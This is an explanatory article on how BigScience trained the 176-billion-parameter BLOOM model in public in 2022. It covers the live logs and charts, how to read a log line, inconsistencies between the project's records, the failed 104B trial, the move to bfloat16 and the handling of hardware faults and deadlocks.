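# How BigScience documented the training of BLOOM in public, 2022

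## What was BLOOM, and why was it unusual to train it in public?

BLOOM is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It has 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers on which its predictions depend, and can generate text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BigScience, an international research workshop coordinated by the AI company Hugging Face, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer from 11 March to 6 July 2022 and released it on 12 July. Its size and design closely resemble those of GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that the American company OpenAI described in 2020. Unusually, BigScience reported on the training through a Twitter account and public logs while it was still running, so outsiders could follow it before anyone knew whether it would succeed.

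### BigScience and the French grant

The project grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face; Stéphane Requena of GENCI, the French agency for high-performance computing; and Pierre-François Lavallée of IDRIS, the computing centre that operates the supercomputer Jean Zay for the national research organisation CNRS. According to *BigScience*, an account by participants (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022), the three began by asking what a cluster with nearly 2,700 GPUs could offer AI research. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many calculations at once.) They soon settled on a language model of the order of 100 billion parameters. They objected that companies trained the existing ones privately, without oversight from other researchers or from the people the technology might hurt.

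The application for computing time listed openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. The release announcement, *Introducing The World's Largest Open Multilingual Language Model* (Hugging Face, 2022), valued the resulting grant from CNRS and GENCI at about €3 million. Hugging Face paid for the infrastructure beyond Jean Zay and assigned more than half a dozen full-time employees to the training. The other collaborators were volunteers or took part by agreement with their employers, according to the model card, the descriptive page that accompanies the model (BigScience, 2022).

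The workshop opened in May 2021 as a year-long effort. In a VentureBeat article during that first year, several organisers named the particle physics laboratory CERN as an inspiration, because physicists there jointly build instruments that no single group could afford.

Counts of the participants vary with the definition. Hugging Face's announcement gives more than 1,000 researchers from over 70 countries and 250 institutions. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022), the main paper on the model, reports that more than 1,200 people registered but only hundreds contributed directly to a released product. Akiki and colleagues counted 308 participants with at least one traceable contribution, who lived in 38 countries. The participants divided themselves among 30 working groups, on subjects from data governance to law. A much smaller group ran the training itself: Hugging Face engineers,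 volunteers from the engineering working group, the administrators of Jean Zay, and developers at Microsoft and NVIDIA whose software the project used.

### How a training run works

A training run is the continuous computation in which a model's parameters change until it predicts text well. It repeats one cycle many thousands of times:

1. Software cuts the training text into tokens, units that may be a whole word or part of one. BLOOM's vocabulary has 250,680 entries.
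2. The model takes in a batch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes the loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted.
4. An algorithm called the optimizer shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This completes one iteration, and the next batch begins.

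For a text of T tokens the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token:

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

A model that assigned equal probability to all 250,680 vocabulary entries would have a loss of about 12.4. At a loss of 2, the model gives the correct token a geometric average probability of about 0.14. The loss should fall steeply at first and then more and more slowly, so engineers watch its curve more closely than any other.

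A full-size BLOOM batch held 2,048 sequences of 2,048 tokens each, or about 4.2 million tokens. The whole run covered 366 billion tokens, or about 87,000 iterations at that batch size, each lasting a little under two minutes.

No single chip could hold the model. According to a project page from the time of the run (BigScience, 2022), one copy needed 48 GPUs. Jean Zay's machines, or nodes, had eight GPUs each, so a copy occupied six nodes. The run used 48 nodes, or 384 GPUs, which held eight copies of the model. Each copy processed its own share of the batch before all eight synchronised. Another four nodes, with 32 GPUs, were kept in reserve in case of hardware failures. Every three hours the software saved a checkpoint from which training could restart. A full checkpoint took up 2.3 terabytes, including 329 gigabytes for the parameters.

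Le Scao and colleagues put the total at 1,082,990 compute hours. That closely matches the dates, since 384 GPUs running continuously for 117 days come to 1,078,272 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour). The figure of 5 million hours in CNRS's press statement, *Release of largest trained open-science multilingual language model ever*, must measure something else, because 384 GPUs would have needed about a year and a half to reach that total.

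Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) planned BLOOM on a fixed budget and could not test every design at full scale. In *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, they compared most of the options on models with 1.3 billion parameters, less than a hundredth of BLOOM's final size, and extrapolated from the results. Some problems appear only in the large run, so only the few people with the money or the grant to attempt one encounter them.

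### What other developers disclosed

By early 2022, developers of the largest models usually published a paper without releasing the model itself. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has a table of settings for eight model sizes, including the number of layers, the batch size and the learning rate (which governs how far each iteration moves the parameters). It also states that every model was trained on 300 billion tokens. OpenAI did not release GPT-3's parameters, or weights, and offered access through a paid interface. Google likewise described its conversational model LaMDA in a paper in January 2022 without releasing the model.

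OpenAI's limited disclosure hindered BigScience's researchers when they compared their test models with OpenAI's. Because OpenAI kept the details of its interface secret, Le Scao and colleagues had to infer the sizes of two of the models behind it by matching benchmark scores against those in the GPT-3 paper. Their own model with 1.3 billion parameters scored slightly below the OpenAI model of the same presumed size. They suspected that the training data explained the difference but could not test this, because outsiders could neither obtain GPT-3's dataset nor rebuild it.

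This was normal, according to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, April 2022). Nearly a dozen models then existed at more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, OpenAI's model of 2019. Almost all belonged to large organisations, which offered them through a commercial interface, on request, or not at all. Such secrecy was customary for models that continue a text, but *BLOOM* (2024), the journal version of BigScience's main paper, added that models that fill in missing words, such as Google's BERT, had a long history of open release.

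GPT-NeoX-20B was the leading exception. EleutherAI, a volunteer collective formed in 2020 to build a public counterpart to GPT-3, trained this 20-billion-parameter model on a documented public dataset. EleutherAI (2022) announced that anyone could download the weights from 9 February 2022, a month before BLOOM's run began. The collective also published its code and promised to release a checkpoint for every 1,000 of the 150,000 training steps. In the paper, the developers also reported a coding error, even though small experiments had shown no effect on performance. The error gave the model two separate normalisation layers instead of the single shared one they had intended, and they noticed it too late to restart.

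### Releasing a model and publishing its making

That admission is a different kind of openness from the download. A model release makes the finished weights available, usually with code and a description. Process transparency means publishing how a model is being made, including mistakes and decisions. A company may release weights without ever mentioning the attempts it abandoned, and a developer could in principle publish every log of a run without releasing the model.

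Weights, checkpoints, papers and records published during training also provide different information. Researchers can use the weights to test what a model does, but not to learn how often the developer restarted training, which settings changed partway through, or why. A paper can supply some of this, but its authors write it once they know the outcome and can choose what to leave out. Developers have much less room to choose when they publish a record during the run. A series of checkpoints shows more than the final weights because it captures how the model changed over time, but it doesn't show why the engineers intervened.

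Hugging Face called BLOOM the first multilingual model "trained in complete transparency". It also said it was releasing intermediate checkpoints together with the optimizer's internal state "for the first time". The second claim needs qualifying for checkpoints, because EleutherAI had already released some for a model about a ninth of BLOOM's size.

EleutherAI could also claim to have the more open process. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, argued that theirs was the only major research lab to work mainly in public. Anyone could join its server on the chat platform Discord, where nearly all channels were open, and read or join discussions of current projects. They objected that BigScience held its discussions on an invitation-only Slack. They had an interest in the comparison, but Akiki and colleagues confirm that participants received access to the Slack channels of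 the working groups they had joined. BigScience kept its working documents in an online folder that by default anyone could read and only group members could edit. The public could therefore read much of its paperwork, but most of the conversation was limited to registered participants. BLOOM was new in applying this approach to a model almost nine times the size of GPT-NeoX-20B, on a public machine, with measurements from the training run open to view.

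Phang and colleagues acknowledged drawbacks to working in public, which help to explain why few others did it. Better-funded groups can take an idea from an open discussion and publish it first, without giving credit. A lab also cannot check every conversation for potentially harmful information, as it can check a model before release. EleutherAI accepted the first risk and relied on its community's norms to deal with the second. A company with competitors and shareholders might well decide differently. Meta did not publish the logbook of its model OPT-175B until May 2022, when BLOOM had been training for almost two months.

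### The project's reasons

Stas Bekman, the Hugging Face engineer who wrote much of the public record of the run, gave the most practical reason in Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*: people often complain about companies withholding their models, while "the hidden knowledge about how to train such models rarely gets any attention". Even with a supercomputer grant, a published architecture and released weights, a research group would still lack what earlier teams had learned from their failures.

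BigScience set out its formal commitments in an ethical charter for its members. The charter's clause on openness distinguishes two dimensions, "one focused on the process, and the other focused on its result". The result is the model, which BigScience promised to release openly while taking account of the risks of its use. The process dimension concerns only who may take part, and invites AI researchers from all over the world to contribute and join. The clause contains no promise to show the work to people who do not join.

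The basis for public logs is the charter's clause on reproducibility, in which BigScience aimed to ensure that others could reproduce its experiments and conclusions. The charter lists sharing meetings and work in progress as one way to do this, though its wording, "publicly shared within the Community", is ambiguous. Few outsiders could ever repeat a computation of a million GPU-hours, so reproducibility for the main run could hardly mean more than releasing the code, the settings and an honest account, which would let others check the work and reuse parts of it. Le Scao and colleagues interpreted the clause this way in the planning paper, where they published the notes of their weekly meetings along with their models and code, and remarked that major works on large language models did not do so.

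The organisers also wanted language communities outside machine learning to be able to examine the new technology, and they connected this wish with openness and reproducibility in a series that the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published. Charts of a loss curve do little for such readers, and the data and the finished model are more relevant to this aim. The project's reasons for openness in general were therefore broader than its reasons for publishing the training run.

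### Records from 2021

By March 2022 the engineers were already routinely keeping public records. In 2021 they had begun two large trial runs on Jean Zay, of models with 13 billion and 104 billion parameters. They ran the larger trial to learn how to deal with unstable training, and it failed. The project's code repository, BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models*, links to each trial's full specification, training script, logs and chronicle, which is BigScience's term for a running record of problems, diagnoses and fixes.

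BigScience's practice of documenting training in public goes back at least to the summer of 2021. The description file for the charts of its 13-billion-parameter run, *tr1-13B-tensorboard* (2021), dates from 5 August, although outsiders may have gained access on a different day. Three weeks later Stanford CRFM (2021), a university centre for research on large models, mentioned the run as in progress. For BLOOM, the engineers again kept a specification, a script, logs and a chronicle, and added a second chronicle, a "prequel", about the preparations.

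## What could an outsider see while BLOOM was training?

BigScience announced the run from its general Twitter account on 15 March 2022, four days after training had started. The post, reproduced by the news site ForkLog (2022), linked to pages about the model, the data and the supercomputer and ended with "Follow it live". A second account, @BigScienceLLM, covered only the run. BigScience lists both accounts on its organisation page. InfoQ's news report *BigScience Releases 176B Parameter AI Language Model BLOOM* (2022) describes the training as "live-tweeted".

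Outsiders could follow the training most easily on Twitter. On a project page, BigScience (2022) also pointed to training charts, a draft model card and intermediate checkpoints, and gave an email address for questions. The engineers' working files were public too.

| Channel | What it offered | Updates | Most useful to |
|---|---|---|---|
| @BigScienceLLM | Posts about the run | During training | General followers |
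| TensorBoard charts | Curves of the loss and other measurements | About hourly | People who could read a training curve |
| Raw log | The same kind of measurements as text, with the program's messages | About hourly | Engineers |
| Training README | Settings, reasons for them, operating instructions | Whenever engineers edited it | Teams planning a run of their own |
| Draft model card | Description, intended uses, risks, a few results | Irregular | Prospective users and non-specialists |
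| Early checkpoint | The unfinished model | Step 80,100, on the card of 17 June | Researchers |
| Question address | A way to write to the training team | On request | Anyone with a specific question |
| Meeting notes | Discussion of design decisions | Weekly in the group that planned the model | Readers interested in reasons |

### How the logs reached the public

Engineers with an account on Jean Zay could watch the log grow line by line. Everyone else relied on a copy. BigScience's *tr11 176B ML*, the run's README (the descriptive file that accompanies a folder of code), documents how the copying worked:

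1. The training program wrote its measurements to a text file and to TensorBoard files on Jean Zay, whose compute nodes had no internet access.
2. Once an hour, a scheduled job copied these files to a public repository on the Hugging Face Hub, the company's site for sharing models and data.
3. The Hub displayed the TensorBoard files as charts, which anyone could open in a web browser.
4. Readers who preferred the text could follow it from home with a short script that BigScience published in its code repository.

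The script checks the length of the log file every five minutes, then downloads and prints only what was added since the previous check. The first time, it downloads the whole file. The public copy changed only about once an hour, so most checks would have found nothing new.

The run completed about 34 iterations an hour at full batch size, so the delay hardly mattered to anyone following the loss curve. It mattered more when something broke, because for up to an hour an outsider could not tell whether the run had stopped or the next copy was simply not due yet.

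Stas Bekman created the log page on 3 March, eight days before the run began, according to the edit history of BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022). He and Thomas Wolf rewrote it between 16 and 18 March, after the announcement. On that page, BigScience (2022) described the project as training a model "in the open" and named Twitter and the charts as the two ways to follow it.

The history of the chart files supports the claim of hourly publication. BigScience's automated account made about 3,000 updates (60 pages of 50 entries), close to the number of hours in the 117-day run, 2,808. It made 22 updates on 5 July and 27 on 6 July, when the updates ended. A team member said on Hugging Face that the log was 133 megabytes and the TensorBoard data was 198 megabytes in 82 files.

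BigScience could publish the charts on Hugging Face's Hub without building its own website. Hugging Face had added a tab for them in June 2021, as its *Training metrics tab* recounts, and used BigScience's failed 104-billion-parameter trial as the example. A year later, up to 30% of new models on the Hub came with such data. Publishing training curves was therefore fairly common by the time BLOOM was finished, but it was uncommon to publish them hour by hour for a model of this size, before anyone knew whether the training would succeed.

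### Reading a line of the log

The log made no concessions to non-specialists. Each progress line packs a dozen or so measurements between vertical bars. In the README, BigScience preserved the line for iteration 85,376 because it marks the end of the first pass through the training data:

| Entry | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Iteration | 85,376 / 115,311 | Updates completed, out of the maximum planned |
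| Consumed samples | 158,692,272 | Text sequences processed so far |
| Consumed tokens | 325,001,773,056 | The same quantity in tokens, at 2,048 per sequence |
| Elapsed time | 104.70 seconds | Duration of one iteration |
| Learning rate | 0.0000115 | Setting that governs the size of each parameter change |
| Global batch size | 2,048 | Sequences processed in one iteration |
| Loss | 1.979558 | Prediction error |
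| Gradient norm | 0.132 | Overall strength of the signal that changes the parameters |
| Skipped and invalid iterations | 0 and 0 | Updates that the program had to discard or could not compute |
| Samples per second | 19.561 | Processing speed |
| TFLOPs | 149.77 | Trillions of arithmetic operations per second on each GPU |

An outsider can check several entries against one another. Dividing 2,048 samples by 104.70 seconds gives 19.56 samples per second, or about 40,000 tokens per second. The gradient norm was well below 1, the level above which the program would have scaled the update down as a precaution.

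The maximum of 115,311 iterations follows from the README's plan for up to 220 million samples. At iteration 85,376, the remaining 61.3 million samples were enough for another 29,935 full batches, which brings the total to 115,311. The engineers stopped earlier, at about iteration 95,000.

Outsiders could even test whether the engineers were keeping to their published settings. The README specifies a learning rate that rises to a peak of 6 × 10⁻⁵ and then falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of that value:

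η = η_min + ½ (η_max − η_min) × [1 + cos(π (s − w) / (D − w))]

Here s is the number of samples processed, w is the length of the warm-up (183,105 samples), and D is the sample count at which the decline would end (200 million). For the sample count in the log line, the formula gives 1.150 × 10⁻⁵, which matches the logged rate.

### The training README

A chart shows that a setting changed, but seldom why. The README often gives the reason, and it also preserves plans that the engineers abandoned. One of these, which a finished paper would probably have left out, was to start with batches of only 16 sequences and increase the size gradually. Measurements showed that each GPU would then perform about 8 trillion operations per second, and that the run would spend days at this speed. A note below the plan records the decision to start with 192 sequences instead, at 73 trillion operations per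 second.

Much of the file is a manual for whoever was on call. It explains how to restart the run, how to stop a job that an absent colleague had launched, and which files to back up every day or two. One example of the cluster's status shows 48 nodes in use, three idle and one out of service. The engineers admitted that after some crashes they could not identify which node was faulty. Every 10,000 iterations they tested the model on 29 language tasks, which took about 20 hours on a single GPU. The README links to a spreadsheet of the results.

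The README also contains a one-line calculation of the time left:

days left = 105 × (341,000,000,000 − tokens processed) / (2,048 × 2,048 × 86,400)

Anyone could estimate the remaining training time from the token count in the public log. Each iteration took about 105 seconds and processed 2,048 × 2,048 tokens. In BigScience's example, the model had processed 192,755,367,936 tokens and had 148.2 billion left, which would take about 35,300 iterations, or 42.95 days. At iteration 85,376, the estimate was 4.6 days.

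The calculation assumes that the machines never stop and that training ends at 341 billion tokens, although the engineers later continued to 366 billion. A separate estimate in the README, for a longer run of 450 billion tokens, is 120.8 days, but it uses a model size of 167 billion parameters instead of BLOOM's 176 billion. With the correct size, the same formula gives 127.3 days.

Bekman wrote much of this documentation. According to Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, Bekman made 680 of the 1,100 changes in BigScience's documentation repository, which had only 15 contributors. These figures include work on the earlier runs.

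### The draft model card and the early version

The model card was the channel best suited to readers outside engineering. It covered intended uses and foreseeable harms, with notes on who each part was for and a glossary of terms such as loss. Margaret Mitchell, the card's first-listed author, added a link to the charts in a change titled *Adds link to the tensorboard, yay!*, while the card's training section still read "In progress".

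People updated the card by hand, so it fell behind the logs. One entry in its edit history at BigScience reads "Updating the loss and ppl values for today", where "ppl" stands for perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. It is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. BigScience's edit *Updates the model card in light of more developed format* produced the version of 3 July but left in place a perplexity of 8.9 from 25 May. Anyone who read only the card that day would have seen a figure more than five weeks old, while the charts were changing every hour.

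The same edit preserves the previous version's heading, dated 17 June 2022, which names step 80,100 as the latest checkpoint. By then the model had processed about 303 billion tokens, or 83% of its eventual total. The card also linked to prompting experiments with interim checkpoints, so outsiders could read the unfinished model's output as well as watch its loss fall. BigScience (2022) later published checkpoints spaced 5,000 steps apart.

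### Discussion behind the records

Outsiders could see much more of the records than of the conversation about them. Analytics India Magazine reported that anyone could view all of BigScience's meeting notes, discussions and code, but this overstates how open the discussions were. Even in the public Hugging Face thread about the logs, one team member asked colleagues to use Slack instead, because the site sent every notification to the whole organisation. Slack was open only to participants, so an outsider may have seen the result of a decision without the exchange that led to it.

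Readers could look for the arguments behind a setting in the weekly meeting notes of the group that planned BLOOM's design. But that group had done most of its work before training began, and its notes were no substitute for the engineers' daily messages during the run.

Outsiders could also write to the address for questions or open an issue (a public query or fault report) in the code repository. Few opened issues. Ecosyste.ms counts 19 over the repository's whole life, from 18 people, at least two of whom were project members.

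### Where the records disagree

BigScience published overlapping records, so readers could compare them. Many of the figures agree. For example, counting forward from iteration 85,376 to 95,000 at full batch size brings the total to 365.4 billion tokens, close to the official 366 billion. Other figures conflict, and BigScience's documents do not explain why.

One conflict concerns dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it does not rely too heavily on any of them. BigScience's README lists dropout of 0.1, inherited from the training software's default settings, but the workshop's main paper on the model states that BigScience used none. Anyone trying to reproduce BLOOM would need to know which is right. The published training script may not settle this, because an inherited default need not appear there.

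The amount of repeated data is also uncertain. If the first pass ended at 325 billion tokens, as the README indicates, the model then trained on about 41 billion tokens a second time. The main paper gives 341 billion tokens of data and 25 billion of repetition. The difference matters to researchers who study how models memorise text, because they need a checkpoint from before the repetition began, and the README recommends the one at step 85,000.

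The README gives 28 June as the end of that first pass, which does not fit the log. At 104.7 seconds each, the remaining 9,624 iterations to step 95,000 would have taken 11.7 days, but the run ended on 6 July, only eight days after 28 June. The draft card's date fits better, because at the same speed the run would have gone from step 80,100 on 17 June to the end of the first pass on about 23 June and to step 95,000 on about 5 July.

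BigScience's final model card gives a training loss of 1.939, a validation loss of 2.061 (the loss on text held back from training) and a perplexity of 7.045. Perplexity should equal e raised to the loss, but e^1.939 is about 6.95 and e^2.061 is about 7.85, so the reported perplexity matches neither. BigScience entered all three figures in a single edit, *Update training statistics*. A reader comparing BLOOM with another model should use the losses or recalculate the perplexity.

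BigScience flagged one larger error itself. It removed most of the test results from the final model card and left a warning that the results had been wrong and that the team had released them without the approval of its own evaluation group.

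## What went wrong during training, and what did the public record say about it?

BigScience's engineers wrote about faults mainly in the chronicles, where they recorded what they suspected, what they tried and whether it worked, which the automatic logs don't show. According to a copy of the repository's front page at Ecosyste.ms, they kept detailed chronicles for only some of the main runs. They condensed their advice into a short file, *Lessons learned*. ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024) lists BLOOM's chronicle and its prequel among other public logbooks, and recommends such records as one of the best ways to learn about unstable training.

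### From symptom to fix in the 13B chronicle

The chronicle of the 13-billion-parameter trial, from the summer of 2021, consists of short, informal notes and pasted error messages. The engineers typically start an entry with a symptom, then either explain the cause and describe the repair or admit that they didn't find the cause.

One entry follows a problem with checkpoints from discovery to fix. The engineers noticed that the files for individual layers were ten times larger than they should have been. They found that PyTorch, the framework underlying the training program, was saving the whole block of memory around each layer's values. The solution was to copy the values out before saving them. Microsoft's developers later corrected this in DeepSpeed, their library for distributing training over many GPUs, and the BigScience engineers shrank the old files with a script.

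In another entry, the engineers wrote that they did not know why a data-loading process had crashed after more than ten hours of training. It had apparently run out of shared memory (memory that several processes can use at once), but each node had 94 gigabytes of it, and checks showed about 1% in use. Two further 20-hour jobs ran normally. The engineers noted that if the crash recurred, they could load the data without helper processes, though this would be slower.

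The engineers could not explain the run's most dramatic event either. They pasted the log lines into the chronicle:

| Iteration | Loss | Loss scale |
|---|---|---|
| 29,040 | 2.768 | 65,536 |
| 29,050 | 7.344 | 8,192 |
| 29,060 | 8.716 | 4,096 |
| 29,070 | 7.654 | 4,096 |
| 29,090 | 6.849 | 4,096 |

Within 20 iterations, the average probability that the model gave to the correct token fell from about 1 in 16 to about 1 in 6,100. This spike in the loss took about 500 iterations, or about three hours, to subside. A second spike, half as high, passed quickly. The team discussed possible causes but reached no definitive answer.

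The program multiplies the loss by the factor in the last column so that very small numbers do not round to zero in a 16-bit format, and it lowers the factor when results become too large for the format. The sixteenfold drop suggests that calculations were overflowing, though the overflow could just as easily have been a result of the spike as its cause.

In August, a faulty GPU crashed the training twice. The first job stopped after many hours with a memory error that the GPU could not correct. Nobody was watching, and SLURM, the software that assigns jobs to Jean Zay's nodes, started the next job on the same node. That job crashed at once with a different message. The engineers suspected the hardware, and the supercomputer's administrators confirmed that it was faulty. The following job happened not to use the bad node.

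The error messages did not identify the node, so the engineers could not tell SLURM to avoid it. They later added a note that a separate log file for each node would solve this. In BLOOM's README the next year, BigScience still listed such files only as a possible remedy.

The trial also lost time while jobs waited in the queue. On 8 August a job finished at about 1 a.m. with no other job queued. An automatic check sent an alert 49 minutes later and another an hour after that. By about 4 a.m. a new job was in the queue, but its estimated start was more than three days away. Actual waits were usually several hours but sometimes reached 30. The engineers learned to queue jobs in chains, and the French August holidays freed enough of the machine for them to use 128 nodes. They stopped the run on 7 September, after about five weeks and 300 billion tokens. For BLOOM they had dedicated nodes, which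 removed most of this problem.

### The failed 104B trial

The next trial, of a 104-billion-parameter model, went much worse. Hugging Face described the months spent on it as "a complete failure" because the loss kept diverging. Yandex Research, which took part in BigScience, later said the trials at this scale were meant to encounter as many instabilities as possible, compare remedies and document the results. Both descriptions may be fair, but the engineers repeatedly tried to rescue the model, which suggests they had also hoped for a stable run.

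The engineers changed the design so often that their documentation became outdated. The first version was unusually wide, with an internal width of 16,384 and only 32 layers. In its README, *tr8 104B wide*, they warned that much of the description was "no longer correct" and referred readers to the chronicle for the changes.

Outsiders could follow the failure in the charts, which an automated account was uploading to BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021) by late September. Each chart's file name includes the time the program began writing it. For the eleventh experiment, BigScience published at least six chart files that begin between 18 and 22 October. One is smaller than 4 kilobytes and was followed by the next 39 minutes later, so that attempt probably failed almost immediately.

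The engineers tried many remedies. The table combines the results in *Lessons learned* with the settings they later chose for BLOOM:

| Change | Result in the 104B trial | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller initial parameters | Much more stable | Adopted, with even smaller values |
| Extra normalisation layer | Helped against spikes from which the model could not recover | Adopted |
| Peak learning rate halved to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Helped, but one huge spike took about 2,000 iterations to recover | Kept at 6 × 10⁻⁵ |
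| Optimizer's β₂ setting lowered from 0.999 to 0.95 | No gain in stability, though training was faster | Adopted |
| Different random seed | The problem usually moved elsewhere | No special seed needed |
| Longer warm-up of the learning rate | No help | Warm-up over 375 million tokens |

The team could also intervene without starting again, by returning to a checkpoint from before the trouble and skipping the batches that had preceded or accompanied it, such as those from iterations 8,401 to 8,800. Sometimes waiting was enough, and the loss returned to its earlier level 2,000 iterations after the spike. More often the model never recovered. Some attempts diverged slowly without a spike.

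The first row of the table concerns the random numbers with which the program fills the model before training. Their standard deviation, σ, was 0.02 by default. Each value inside a layer is a sum of h products, where h is the layer's width, so the variance of that sum grows roughly with hσ². At a width of 11,600, which the engineers used in later attempts, the default gives hσ² = 4.6. They replaced it with

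σ = √(2 / 5h)

which keeps hσ² at 0.4 for any width and gives σ ≈ 0.0059 here. For BLOOM they chose √(1 / 3h), the formula that Microsoft and NVIDIA had used for a model with 530 billion parameters. With BLOOM's width of 14,336, σ was 0.0048, about a quarter of the default. Bekman and Foreman (2024), in *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities*, recall that the 104B model could not get past its first few thousand iterations until the team found that the default was too large.

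### From float16 to bfloat16

The engineers' main suspect was the number format. Training programs do most of their arithmetic in 16 bits because this is faster and takes half the memory of the 32-bit format. The 104B trial used float16, and BLOOM used bfloat16, which divides the same 16 bits differently:

| Format | Bits for the exponent (range) | Bits for the fraction (precision) | Largest number |
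|---|---|---|---|
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |
| float32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ |

In float16, 255 × 255 = 65,025 just fits, but 256 × 256 = 65,536 overflows. Hugging Face's article gives the first product as an example of overflow, which is a small error. The overflowed result becomes infinity, and the error can spread to everything calculated from it. Scaling the loss helps, but the margin shrinks as models get larger. The developers of the 530-billion-parameter model advised BigScience against float16 for the same reason.

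BigScience could not easily have switched to bfloat16 earlier. The trials ran on V100 GPUs, an older NVIDIA chip that does not support the format, and the team did not get access to the newer A100s until shortly before BLOOM's run. Olatunji Ruwase, a DeepSpeed developer, wrote the optimizer needed for bfloat16 in January 2022, and the engineers were still fixing bugs in it in the last weeks before the run started.

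Bfloat16's wider range leaves it with less precision. The format has no number between 256 and 258, so adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again. A program that added up many small parameter changes in bfloat16 would lose some of them. The new optimizer therefore summed the changes in float32 and kept a float32 copy of the parameters, which it updated and then rounded to bfloat16 for the next iteration.

The second precaution was the extra normalisation layer, which sits directly after the embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers, and rescales those numbers to a standard spread. The engineers got the idea from bitsandbytes, a software library with a similar component. Because the layer has its own parameters, they had to include it from the first iteration. In Le Scao and colleagues' tests on small models, the layer worsened performance on tasks for which the model had seen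 no examples. BigScience accepted this for the sake of stability, but acknowledged that bfloat16 might have made the layer unnecessary.

It is uncertain which change made BLOOM's training succeed. In *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, Bekman and Foreman (2024) blame the earlier problems on float16 and "data that had a lot of garbage in it", and credit the new number format, cleaner data and the normalisation layer together. Elsewhere they call the smaller initial parameters crucial. BLOOM had all four changes, so its success does not show how much each contributed. Separating their effects would have required more runs at a similar scale, which BigScience did not have the resources for.

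### Faults in the main run

According to Hugging Face, the two months before training were harder than the training itself. Some faults appeared only when the engineers began using all 48 nodes. The program would hang, meaning it stopped making progress without crashing.

The engineers found two remedies. One was to make the processor wait for a GPU to finish its current instructions before sending more, which it normally doesn't do. In theory this should have slowed training badly, but BigScience measured little or no effect. The other was to divide the parameters into smaller groups for the optimizer, because the large groups used too much of the nodes' ordinary memory. Neither problem would have appeared in a test on only a few nodes.

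After that, the loss was steady. It spiked once and recovered within 200 iterations, or about six hours, so the engineers had to intervene less than Meta's did with OPT-175B. Most of the remaining trouble came from hardware. On a new cluster of about 400 GPUs, one or two failed each week. All copies of the model synchronised after every iteration, so a single failure stopped the other 383 GPUs in the run. The software then restarted training from the last checkpoint using a spare node while the administrators replaced the broken part.

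With a checkpoint every three hours, a crash at a random moment destroys 1.5 hours of work on average. One or two failures a week come to between 17 and 33 over 117 days:

- at one failure a week, 17 × 1.5 ≈ 25 hours
- at two failures a week, 33 × 1.5 ≈ 50 hours

This is 1 to 2% of the run's 2,808 hours, or roughly 10,000 to 19,000 GPU-hours. The estimate leaves out the time needed to restart.

The engineers originally planned to save a checkpoint every 250 iterations, or about every eight hours at full batch size. At that interval, they would have lost 67 to 134 hours to the same failures. In the README, they wrote that a crash "just last night" had destroyed a few hours of work, and proposed saving every four hours as a compromise. They eventually settled on every 100 iterations.

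Saving more often also has a cost, since each checkpoint interrupted training for about 40 seconds. At three-hour intervals this adds up to some 10 hours over the run. If C is the time needed to save and M the average time between failures, the interval that wastes the least time is approximately

T = √(2CM)

If saving a checkpoint takes 40 seconds (C) and failures occur every 3.5 to 7 days on average (M), the best interval between saves (T) is 1.4 to 1.9 hours. Saving that often would have recovered at most about half a percent of the run, and it would have produced many more checkpoints of 2.3 terabytes each. Disk space was already short enough to stop the training at least once, so saving every three hours was sensible.

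Full disks and a fault in PyTorch caused several longer stoppages, of 5 to 10 hours each. Five of these would have taken as much time as all the GPU failures combined. The automation handled crashes well but was less useful when a job hung, because the hourly check tested only whether a job was running or waiting to run, and a hung job still counts as running.

Judging by the public log, the stoppages and repeated work must have taken less than a tenth of the total time. At the logged speed of about 40,000 tokens per second, 366 billion tokens would take 106 days, and the run lasted 117. The extra 11 days also include time lost to the slow start with small batches and to the final stretch from 4 July, when the engineers had reduced the run to 24 nodes.

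### The kill switch

The engineers also had to work around a SLURM restriction that kept them from stopping jobs their colleagues had started. The BLOOM team was spread between Europe and western Canada, so someone could watch the run at most hours without a formal night shift, but that person often hadn't started the job.

Their solution was a file with an agreed name:

1. The training program looked for the file when it started and before every iteration.
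2. Any member of the group could create the file.
3. On finding it, the program saved a checkpoint and exited, so no work was lost.
4. Any jobs queued behind it started, found the file and exited too, until someone deleted it.

Hugging Face reported that this method worked well in 90% of cases. Sometimes the job saved its checkpoint but failed to exit, and if its owner was away, the others had to wait about 15 minutes for it to time out. The method also can't stop a program that hangs in the middle of an iteration, because the program never reaches the step where it checks for the file.

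### The deadlock of 18 May

On 18 May 2022 the run hung in this way while calculating the validation loss, at the second of several sets of held-back text. It was a deadlock, in which parts of a program wait for one another indefinitely, and the team had encountered it before. Bekman published the diagnosis and the repair with the code, under the username stas00 (2022), in *[valid] deadlock workaround*.

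To find the cause, the engineers used py-spy, a tool that prints the line of code where a running process is stuck. They used SLURM to run it across the nodes because hundreds of processes were involved. *Diagnosing Hangings and Deadlocks in Multi-Node Multi-GPU Python Programs* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) explains the method. Each node writes its own file, which helps locate the problem, and the tracing job must request no GPUs, or it will wait for the stuck job to release them. Bekman said the tracer worked perfectly "this time".

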